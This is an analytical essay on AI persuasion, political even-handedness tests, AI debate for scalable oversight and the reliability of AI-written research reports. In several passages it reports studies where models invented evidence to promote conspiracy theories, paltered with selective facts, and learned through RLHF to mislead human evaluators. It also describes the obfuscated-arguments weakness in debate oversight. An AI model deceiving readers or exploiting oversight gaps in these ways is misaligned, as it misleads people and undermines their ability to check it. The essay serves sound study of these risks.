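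This is weak evidence about how persuasive the ads were, because there was no comparison group. Republicans might have done even worse without them, and a polling error of four points would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. Ads also can't answer a voter's objections, and AI did best in experiments when it could do so. Even the text messages were only partly a test of persuasion, because CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using them to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

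Tadepalli's other main example is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Since these operations failed to find an audience, they tell us little about whether their posts would have persuaded readers. The report was also limited to operations OpenAI had detected.

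The lack of evidence counts against a large effect, because somebody would probably have noticed if AI could swing elections by ten points. But it can't rule out small shifts, so Tadepalli's flat "no" on whether laboratory persuasion carries over into the real world is too strong. Kalla's experiment, published nine days later, supports a narrower version of the argument much better than the election results do, because it had a control group.

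Tadepalli calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and tend to trust the AI by default. Simon argues more cautiously that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He accepts that AI can change minds but doubts that it will make as much difference as some people claim. Simon's view fits the evidence better because it allows for large effects on people who are already paying attention.

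Chatbots could also influence people too slowly for these tests to detect. Badouard notes that chatbots seem human and, unlike newspapers and television, can keep up personalised conversations for months. He wonders how many French voters, on the day of the presidential election's first round (18 April 2027), will ask their chatbot whom to vote for based on those conversations. Rivals can answer a campaign's messages, but if most chatbots shared a political slant, their users might not hear it challenged. Researchers would then also struggle to find comparable people who hadn't been exposed to it.

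This is hard to test. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that chat logs record natural behavior but aren't designed to show what caused a change, and that chatbot companies own much of the data. Kalla's result is some evidence against slow influence, because eight weeks of arguments in one direction should have started to add up. But the experiment covered only one policy, and a slant in how models explain the economy could appear in answers on many subjects over many years.

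### Someone who asks about AGI and poverty

Kalla's reassurance depends on chatbots being unable to force anyone into an argument, so it doesn't apply to people who ask for one. Someone who asks for an analysis of whether AGI will make most people poor has chosen the topic and the source, and will probably read the answer closely. That is much closer to the open conversation than to the stealth condition, so 0.36 standard deviations is a better starting estimate than 0.034. This is an inference, because Kalla didn't study people who had asked for the argument.

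In ordinary use, an AI may change people's minds about as much without being told to persuade them. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) compared an AI instructed to persuade with one that had no such instruction but could still give relevant facts and counterarguments. The AI without the instruction reduced belief by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference between the two. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief much less. If these results carry over to arguments about AGI, an essay that a model presents as neutral analysis could change a reader's views about as much as open advocacy.

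Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may make it slightly less persuasive. In the same experiments, the AI still produced a reduction of 9.1 points after such a warning, which wasn't detectably smaller than the reduction without one. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment conducted in the UK in July, found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. These results may be compatible, because the interval in *Just the Facts* allowed for the warning to shrink the effect by up to about 6 points, and people may react differently to a warning when the subject is a conspiracy theory.

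Someone who types "make the case that AGI will bring mass poverty" has in effect given themselves this warning, but someone who asks for "an analysis" hasn't and may be less guarded if the answer is one-sided.

The effect may also be smaller than in the open conversation, because a single essay tends to persuade less than a conversation and someone who asks for the poverty argument may already agree with it. The reader can also ask for the opposite argument a minute later, which most participants in persuasion experiments had no reason to do.

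Other evidence about people who invite an argument is scarce. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics of AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran on Reddit's Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and ask others to challenge it. The experiment was unauthorised and ended early. Few researchers are likely to repeat it in that form, but some could run a similar study openly by inviting chatbot users who had just requested an argument to take a short survey.

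AI essays about AGI could have a large effect on their readers without visibly changing public opinion. If 1% of a country's adults read one and each reader's opinion moved by 9 points on a 100-point scale (typically about 0.36 standard deviations), average opinion would shift by 0.09 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

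## Can one model argue both sides, and does the truer side win?

Leading models will usually write the case for mass poverty and the case for mass abundance about equally well. Comparing the two cases would still help if arguments for true conclusions were more persuasive, an effect researchers call a truth advantage. In the best experiments so far, AI raised people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, so the truth had no consistent advantage. Having two models argue in front of a judge works better, at least when the judge is human and the question has a known answer.

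### Asking for both sides

AI companies test whether their models are even-handed, meaning that they argue opposing positions equally well and equally willingly when users ask. The usual method is to give a model two prompts that make the same request for opposite sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. A grader, often another model, then compares the two responses.

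Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 of these pairs. The prompts covered 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and asked for writing such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses by comparing their depth, engagement and evidence, so a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. It also recorded whether each response acknowledged the opposing view and whether the model refused the request.

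Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, but only 9% of the time.

Anthropic used its own model as the grader, which looks like a conflict of interest, but Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than Claude. GPT-5 also agreed with the grader on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85% agreement among human graders on a similar task. The models may still agree because they share a blind spot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked.

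Claude also ran with Anthropic's usual background instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. This may have lowered GPT-5's score, although Gemini scored highest without them. All six models are now old, and a model that is even-handed on paired requests may still give unstable answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, some still switched sides in response to loaded wording.

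Even-handed models can still write one-sided essays. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but in only 46% of its responses. Leaving them out is reasonable in a joke, or in an essay that someone explicitly wants to be partisan, but a reader who asks for the case for mass poverty will often have to ask for the objections separately.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different kind of test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions per topic ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, such as the tested model stating political opinions as its own or amplifying the user's anger. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced a moderate amount, and the liberal ones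 had the strongest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias, but most responses aren't about politics. If about 3% are, roughly the share of conversations that Zu found, as many as one in 300 political responses could show such signs. That is still low, but OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only when the user hasn't asked for it. If a user asked for the case that AGI will bring mass poverty, an essay that left out every argument for abundance wouldn't be counted as biased for that omission.

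Both companies' scores measure even-handedness, not which side is right. A model that argued equally well that the Earth is flat and that it is round would get a perfect score.

Two essays of equal quality may also differ in how much they persuade. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment that measured models' opinions on subjective questions and then had them argue for different positions. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality in side-by-side comparisons, especially for clarity and relevance. A grader who looks only at quality could therefore miss that a model argues more persuasively for its preferred side, or even conclude the opposite. If a model predicts that AGI will leave workers with a bare minimum, as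 most of those on Opper's panels did, its essay on poverty might be more persuasive than its essay on abundance, even if the abundance essay looked better.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, that tested whether truth itself makes an AI more persuasive. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then had a text conversation with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

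They used people who were unsure so that the same kind of person would hear each side. If they had compared believers who heard a correction with sceptics who heard a conspiracy theory, differences between the two groups could have explained any difference in the results. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so the AI that argued against a theory was nearly always right.

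One participant in the second experiment gave a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the rating rose to 99%. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10%.

Few people changed their beliefs that much, but the average effects were also large. The table shows the change in belief, in points, and the share of the AI's claims supporting the theory that were false, according to a fact-checking model.

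| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first experiment, the false side did 1.5 points better, with an interval from 1.0 point worse to 4.0 points better, so any average advantage for the true side was probably no larger than one point. In the second, the true side did 1.0 point better, and an advantage of up to 3.6 points is consistent with the data. The newer models differed, with Claude more persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories and Gemini more persuasive when arguing against them.

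People didn't notice that they were hearing falsehoods, or at least didn't hold it against the AI. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they learned more new information from them. They rated the AI that argued for a theory and the AI that argued against it as about equally unbiased. These ratings may partly be due to participants having picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the AI that argued against a theory was contradicting them.

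In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth, a difference the averages don't show. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. Some of the difference could come from the scale, though, because people can rise by 40 points only if they start at 60 or below, and fall by 40 only if they start at 40 or above. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall.

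### Corrections, and an instruction to be accurate

After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, the researchers told them that it had probably misled them. A new copy of the AI then rebutted the first copy's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. The second experiment gave a similar result. In the fourth, the researchers also corrected people who had heard the case against their theory, and the effect of that case survived, so people weren't simply agreeing with whichever AI they had talked to last.

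This result is encouraging, but the test was unusually favourable. The correction came straight away, and the AI that gave it could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instruction to deceive. Nobody tells readers of a misleading essay about AGI that it needs correcting, and nobody could correct it with the same confidence.

The third experiment tested a much simpler safeguard, which was to tell standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The instruction barely changed the effect of its arguments against conspiracy theories but cut the effect of its arguments for them from 11.9 points to 4.6.

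This drop had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for roughly three of the seven lost points. The other four were lost because the model was less persuasive even when it did argue for the theory, raising belief by about 7.6 points, or 64% of its earlier effect.

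GPT-5.2 behaved like this without any such instruction. Costello and colleagues told it, like the other models in the fourth experiment, that it could invent evidence, but it argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest. The people it was supposed to convince became 14 points less convinced on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed their instructions, so developers can evidently build this resistance into a leading model but often haven't.

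The safeguard depends on the model being able to identify the false side. GPT-4o could determine from its training that the Moon landings happened, but no model can determine that way whether AGI will make most people poor. An instruction to be accurate would therefore remove invented statistics from both essays without weakening the wrong one more than the other.

Even with the instruction, the model increased belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, mostly with true statements. It picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that made them innocent. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion it is meant to support. Checking every figure in an essay on AGI therefore doesn't establish that the essay's conclusion is true.

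The truer side did have a clear advantage in changing what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After participants heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than nine points, even though these models had changed people's private beliefs by more than 20 points.

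The researchers used mock posts to avoid spreading real conspiracy theories. One likely explanation for the advantage is that people worry about looking foolish. If so, it may not extend to AGI, since predicting either mass poverty or mass abundance is respectable in some circles and neither prediction will embarrass anyone for years.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while frequent users of AI were somewhat harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

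### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Costello and colleagues held the goal fixed and made the AI more accurate. In their 2025 *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues instead experimented with ways to make AI more persuasive about UK policies and checked how these affected its accuracy. Where extra training and instructions to supply facts made the AI more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

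In those experiments, extra claims went with larger effects whether or not they were accurate, so the evidence doesn't show that lies persuade better than facts. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce as many relevant facts as possible runs out of good ones and starts using doubtful ones. Persuasion and inaccuracy would then rise together because both increase with the number of claims.

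The conspiracy experiments fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4o made about 12 checkable claims per conversation whether or not it was told to be accurate, and the instruction barely reduced its persuasiveness when the facts supported its side. Among the three newer models that usually promoted the theories, Gemini made the largest share of false claims and was the least persuasive. Three models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a pattern, but making a larger share of false claims clearly wasn't enough to make a model more persuasive.

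The result on UK policies doesn't show whether the truer side wins, because a policy such as raising the pension age has no true side. But it means that a developer who trains a model to be as convincing as possible may unintentionally make it less reliable. An essay on AGI from such a model could contain more statistics, and a larger share of them would be wrong.

### Two models and a judge

In most persuasion experiments, the participant hears one side. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers developed it mainly for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors can't do or check themselves. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of asking an AI for a big report on public policy, which fairly describes an essay on AGI and living standards.

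*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets out the basic version, in which a human judge chooses between two answers to a question. Suppose the question is whether a long report found that wages had fallen, and only the debaters can read the report. One quotes a sentence about a 5% fall in clerks' pay. The other quotes the next sentence, about a 3% rise in average pay. The judge now knows enough to answer, but would probably have got it wrong after hearing only the first debater.

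Researchers hope that, in a debate, keeping a false story consistent is harder than exposing its weak points, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) explains. They test this by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong, and with judges deciding without any arguments.

Two papers from 2024 set the pattern for later work. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which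 a single model argues for one answer. It also beat judging without any arguments when only the debaters could see the source text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

That exception matters for the AGI question because nobody has a hidden text that shows what will happen to wages. Debaters could still teach the judge something by citing economic research the judge hasn't read, but that research wouldn't contain the answer.

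Later experiments used subjects judges already had opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers factual claims about COVID-19. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and model judges playing people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time. The models may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data could have included many of the answers.

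The most recent results favour human judges over weaker AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate made people more accurate. People who started out less confident benefited more, and those who were highly confident afterwards were more likely to be right. For weaker AI judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines. With only ten topics, the results could depend a lot on which discoveries the researchers chose.

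*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about AI judges, but its experiments concern the narrower task of deciding how much to reward a stronger model in training. The judge sees a problem, the stronger model's proposed answer, and a critic's argument about that answer. A weak judge may find it easier to assess a specific objection than to choose between two full cases.

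The same paper summarises work by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games and rated the players' skill the way chess players are rated. For a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate worked best of the methods they tried. But every method worked less well as the overseen system got stronger, so success with today's models doesn't guarantee success with much better ones.

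### A flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument too complicated to refute. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, described this discovery in an 80,000 Hours interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026. While at OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. Barnes changed the rules to stop several other ways for dishonest debaters to win, but then she found this one, which she couldn't stop.

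In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater would give a long argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who really knew of a mistake could point to it.

An error in a long argument can be hard to find. Suppose an argument that AGI will raise everyone's wages has 70 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 70 are right is 0.99^70, or about 49%. The critic has good reason to doubt the conclusion, but any single step the judge asks about will almost certainly be right.

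Such mistakes are easy to miss in economic models of AGI. Ho could check an AI's copy of Epoch's model against the original, but two debaters arguing about a new model would have no original to check against, and the honest one might not know where the error was.

Researchers have proposed solutions to obfuscated arguments, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines as arguments with a flaw that neither debater could find with a feasible amount of computation. The paper relies on a new form of debate that the researchers believe avoids the problem. In an online discussion, Irving lists three conditions for guarantees of this kind, one of which is that the first debater knows how to answer the relevant claims correctly. That condition is hard to meet when the claims are about an economy that doesn't exist yet.

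Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that they threaten every scalable oversight method for superhuman AI, not just debate. He also said that current models' debates break down after a few turns, while people can argue for hours. In the online discussion, he wrote that later oversight experiments have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem. The good results from 2024 to 2026 therefore come mostly from fairly short exchanges in which the problem may not have had a chance to appear.

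In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's record in *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond the reach of today's human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, but he is optimistic only about what research could achieve. Less than two months earlier, he had said that none of the scalable oversight methods now in use definitely work at scale.

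### When there is no right answer to find

Almost all of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers can't count how often the truth wins without knowing what it is. The fact-checkers knew that most of the conspiracy theories were false, and the stories and physics problems had correct answers. Researchers could count how often each side wins a debate about whether AGI brings mass poverty or mass abundance, but they couldn't tell whether the winner was right.

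The experiment on models arguing for and against their own beliefs is an exception, because it used subjective questions. When the debaters took turns, the one who went second had a significant advantage, which suggests that speaking order might also help decide a debate about AGI. Karpathy's change of mind fits this result, although the order may not have been the cause. Given a choice, the models also tended to defend the position that suited the judge's persona instead of the one they believed. If two models could choose their sides in front of a reader who fears for her job, both might argue that AGI will bring mass poverty.

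Researchers can control some of these influences by assigning the sides, running each debate in both orders and using several models. They can also separate out the parts of the question that have answers. For example, a judge who has never read Anthropic's economic model could use a debate to check whether an essay fairly reports that model's assumptions, which is much like the question about clerks' pay.

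Forecasting the results of economic experiments would be a harder test. Researchers have already asked models to predict studies' results from economists' research plans. Two models could argue for opposite predictions before the results came out, and the researchers could later count how often the judge had sided with the correct one. As with questions about life after AGI, neither debater would know the answer, but the results would be available within a year or two.

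## How far should a reader trust AI-written social analysis?

A convincing AI-written essay on AGI and living standards is weak evidence for its conclusion, because a good model could have written it even if the conclusion were false. The facts and objections in the essay can still be strong evidence, but only for a reader who checks them.

### How much a convincing essay should change a belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will bring mass poverty. She asks a model to argue that it will, and finds the argument convincing. Suppose also that the model produces a convincing argument 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false.

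Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims like this one are true, and the model writes convincing cases for 285 of the true claims and 630 of the 700 false ones. Only 285 of those 915 cases, or 31%, have a true conclusion. A convincing essay should therefore raise the reader's belief in the claim by about one percentage point, from 30% to 31%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more directly. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The rule for using it is

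odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Her odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and rise to 0.45, which is a probability of 31%.

She would learn more by asking the model which outcome is more likely. If it is right 70% of the time, it predicts poverty for 210 of the 300 true claims and also for 210 of the 700 false ones. Half of its poverty predictions are correct, so if it predicts poverty, her belief in that outcome should rise from 30% to 50%.

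All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how often models answer this question correctly, and there are no past transitions to AGI to test them on. Their accuracy could also depend on who asks. If the reader sounds worried about her job, a sycophantic model might predict mass poverty 80% of the time when it's coming and 60% of the time when it isn't. Her belief that it's coming should then rise only to 36%.

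Real readers who ask for a one-sided case probably move by more than one point. In the 2025 experiments on UK policies, a 200-word message shifted agreement by about 7 points, although agreement with a policy isn't the same as a probability.

The calculation applies to a reader who knows only that the essay convinced her. If she also learned from it that rich countries already make large transfers to people who don't work, she should weigh that fact separately, and it could matter far more than the fact that she was convinced.

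### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human ratings, so it rewards the model for being right only as far as the raters can tell. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this training when raters often can't tell whether an answer is right.

In one study, a small model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. The researchers compared the model before and after training it to win approval.

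In one version, the training signal came from users' preferences on a public site for comparing chatbots. Approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. A signal based on people's judgements of similar arguments had a similar effect, raising this rate from 41.0% to 65.1%.

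The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments with subtle errors about cause and effect, even though nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

These models had only seven billion parameters, and developers now use many other training signals, so the percentages probably don't describe today's systems. But the cause of the problem still applies, because the evaluators missed many wrong answers even though the passage contained the right one. Someone rating an essay on AGI has no such passage, so she is even less likely to reward the model for being correct rather than convincing.

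### Many readers, few models

A popular model's mistake about AGI and wages can reach millions of people who all think they have done their own research, whereas a newspaper columnist's mistake may never reach readers of other newspapers.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how little extra copies of a model add. The researchers had ten copies trade in a simulated prediction market and recorded which questions each got wrong. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. The number of independent forecasters that N such copies are worth is

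N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

This comes to about 1.4 for ten copies and would be only about 1.5 for a thousand. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Asking a model from another company should help more, but it isn't clear how much more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are effectively one oracle with some noise.

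That conclusion is too strong. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome, which alone creates a high correlation. If half the events happened, two people who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we look at.

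A simpler result from Spiro is more convincing. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Because they all erred in the same direction, averaging their estimates wouldn't remove the error.

Suppose the reader who started with a 30% belief in mass poverty asks two models that are each right 70% of the time, and both predict poverty. If their errors are independent, her belief should rise to 70%. If the second model always repeats the first, her belief should stay at the 50% it reached after the first answer. Leading models' errors are presumably partly correlated, but nobody knows how strongly for questions about AGI.

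Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, by comparing Metaculus forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's launch on 179 questions that were open at the time. The comparison found no detectable influence. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually practised, so they may be much less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

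Models may get their biases from people more than people get theirs from models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters' biases in five subject areas already closely resembled the models' biases, as you would expect if the models had learned them from human writing. Five areas is a very small sample, but if most published writing about automation shares a mistake, models could repeat it to everyone who asks.

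### Errors in cited reports

An essay with links looks easier to trust. AI companies now offer "deep research" tools that search the web and write long reports with a source for most claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. An AI judge made the last two decisions, after people had reviewed some of its verdicts.

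| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

At these rates, a report with twenty cited claims would have about five unsupported ones if Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it and about twelve if GPT-5 Mini did. The links nearly always lead somewhere sensible, so clicking on a few to check that they do is almost worthless.

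The problem got worse when the models did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links stayed just as relevant. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of which source contained which fact.

But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because the judge also failed claims that the cited page didn't mention. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. The models are also no longer the newest, and later ones may do better.

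Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's tool to 94% for Claude with search. In another, which used tasks from real customers, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The results evidently depend a lot on the task and how strict the grading is, but even in the best result, about one citation in seventeen was wrong.

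In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors come from in three open-source research systems. In these, some agents read web pages, others turn the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

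Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations. In the system the researchers examined most closely, the orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and about 31% of its errors were statements not fully supported by anything it had read. These figures are approximate, because the automated method matched human verdicts on only 76% of sentences. They still suggest that a reader will get more reliable results by giving a model one economics paper and asking what the paper assumes than by asking for a report on forty papers.

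An AI-written report can contain errors even when every number in it is right. *DeepFact* (2026) classifies mistakes in AI research reports, including dropping a condition that a finding depends on, citing contradictory studies as if they agreed, and reporting a "50% gain" on something that started at 0.2%. All three would be easy to make in an essay on AGI, where the most striking economic results hold only under particular assumptions.

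### The case for using AI anyway

Readers who turn to human experts instead may not get more reliable forecasts. The experts in Tetlock's study did barely better than chance, and simple rules such as extending the recent trend beat most of them. One big idea probably makes for a better essay, but the experts who explained everything with one did worse than those who drew on many.

The likelihood ratio applies to human writers too. An economist known for expecting abundance will probably publish a convincing case for it whether or not it's coming, so her essay is not much better evidence than one a model wrote on request. It would be better evidence if it contradicted her earlier view, or if she had a good record on related predictions.

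Tetlock's result is about experts, and some people forecast well. In Spiro's data, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084, where lower is better, while the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Those models were older and couldn't search for news, and the best AI systems have since roughly caught up with the best people on short-term questions. Neither people nor AI systems have a record of forecasting transformed economies, so a reader has little reason to trust a human's judgment about AGI much more than a model's.

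A model can also be useful even if its verdict is worthless. In the experiments against elite debaters, the AI made far more factual claims than the debaters. Many such claims may be irrelevant or wrong, but one could be about something the reader would never have thought of, such as what happens to rents. She can then look for evidence about rents elsewhere, without having to trust the model.

This works because finding a reason and checking it are separate jobs. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation to compare models on mathematics that people may struggle to follow. One model answers a question, others try to find a specific error in the answer, and if the AI judges disagree, a person decides whether the alleged error is real. Someone who couldn't verify a 50-page proof may still see that one step doesn't follow from the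 one before.

Marro and colleagues note that a confirmed error shows an answer is wrong, but an answer with no confirmed errors may still contain some that its critics missed. They tested the method only in mathematics and warn that some subjects don't have errors that people can check in isolation. Economics has some checkable errors, such as misquoted figures, but people can't easily confirm that a doubtful assumption about how governments will behave in 2050 is wrong.

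### Checking an argument for mass poverty

The following invented argument is typical of what a model might write:

> Anthropic forecasts that workers' share of US income will fall from 60% to 45% by 2030. By 2035, American unemployment will be above 10%. Once AI can do nearly all work, wages will fall below the cost of living, and the owners of the machines will have no reason to share their income. Most people will therefore be poor. No decent society should accept this.

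A reader can start by splitting it into claims and deciding what kind each one is.

| Claim | Kind | What would count for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic forecasts a fall from 60% to 45% | Factual | The original publication |
| Unemployment will be above 10% in 2035 | Resolvable | Official statistics in 2036, and other forecasts until then |
| If AI does nearly all work, wages will fall below the cost of living | Conditional | Economic models and their assumptions about prices and investment |
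| If that happens, owners won't share their income | Conditional | Evidence on why governments redistribute |
| No decent society should accept this | Evaluative | The reader's own values |

Splitting the argument shows that the last sentence makes it more forceful but doesn't support its prediction. The "therefore" depends entirely on the two conditional claims, and neither has a source. The closest evidence that splitting helps comes from AI forecasters, which became slightly more accurate when they broke questions into smaller ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps people who read AI-written essays.

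**A reader can check the factual claim at its source.** The figures of 60% and 45% are correct, but they come from the most extreme of three scenarios, not from a forecast. Anthropic attached no probabilities to the scenarios, and workers' total income hardly changes in the most extreme one. Corrected this way, the claim gives much less support to a prediction of poverty.

There is good evidence that such checks will find errors, since Onweller and colleagues found so many, but weaker evidence that readers will notice them. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the source and were paid more for correct answers, but still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Three minutes may be too short. Asking another model to check is quicker but also unreliable. In an example from *DeepFact*, a model judged that a source supported a sentence, but the human checker found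 that the source contradicted it.

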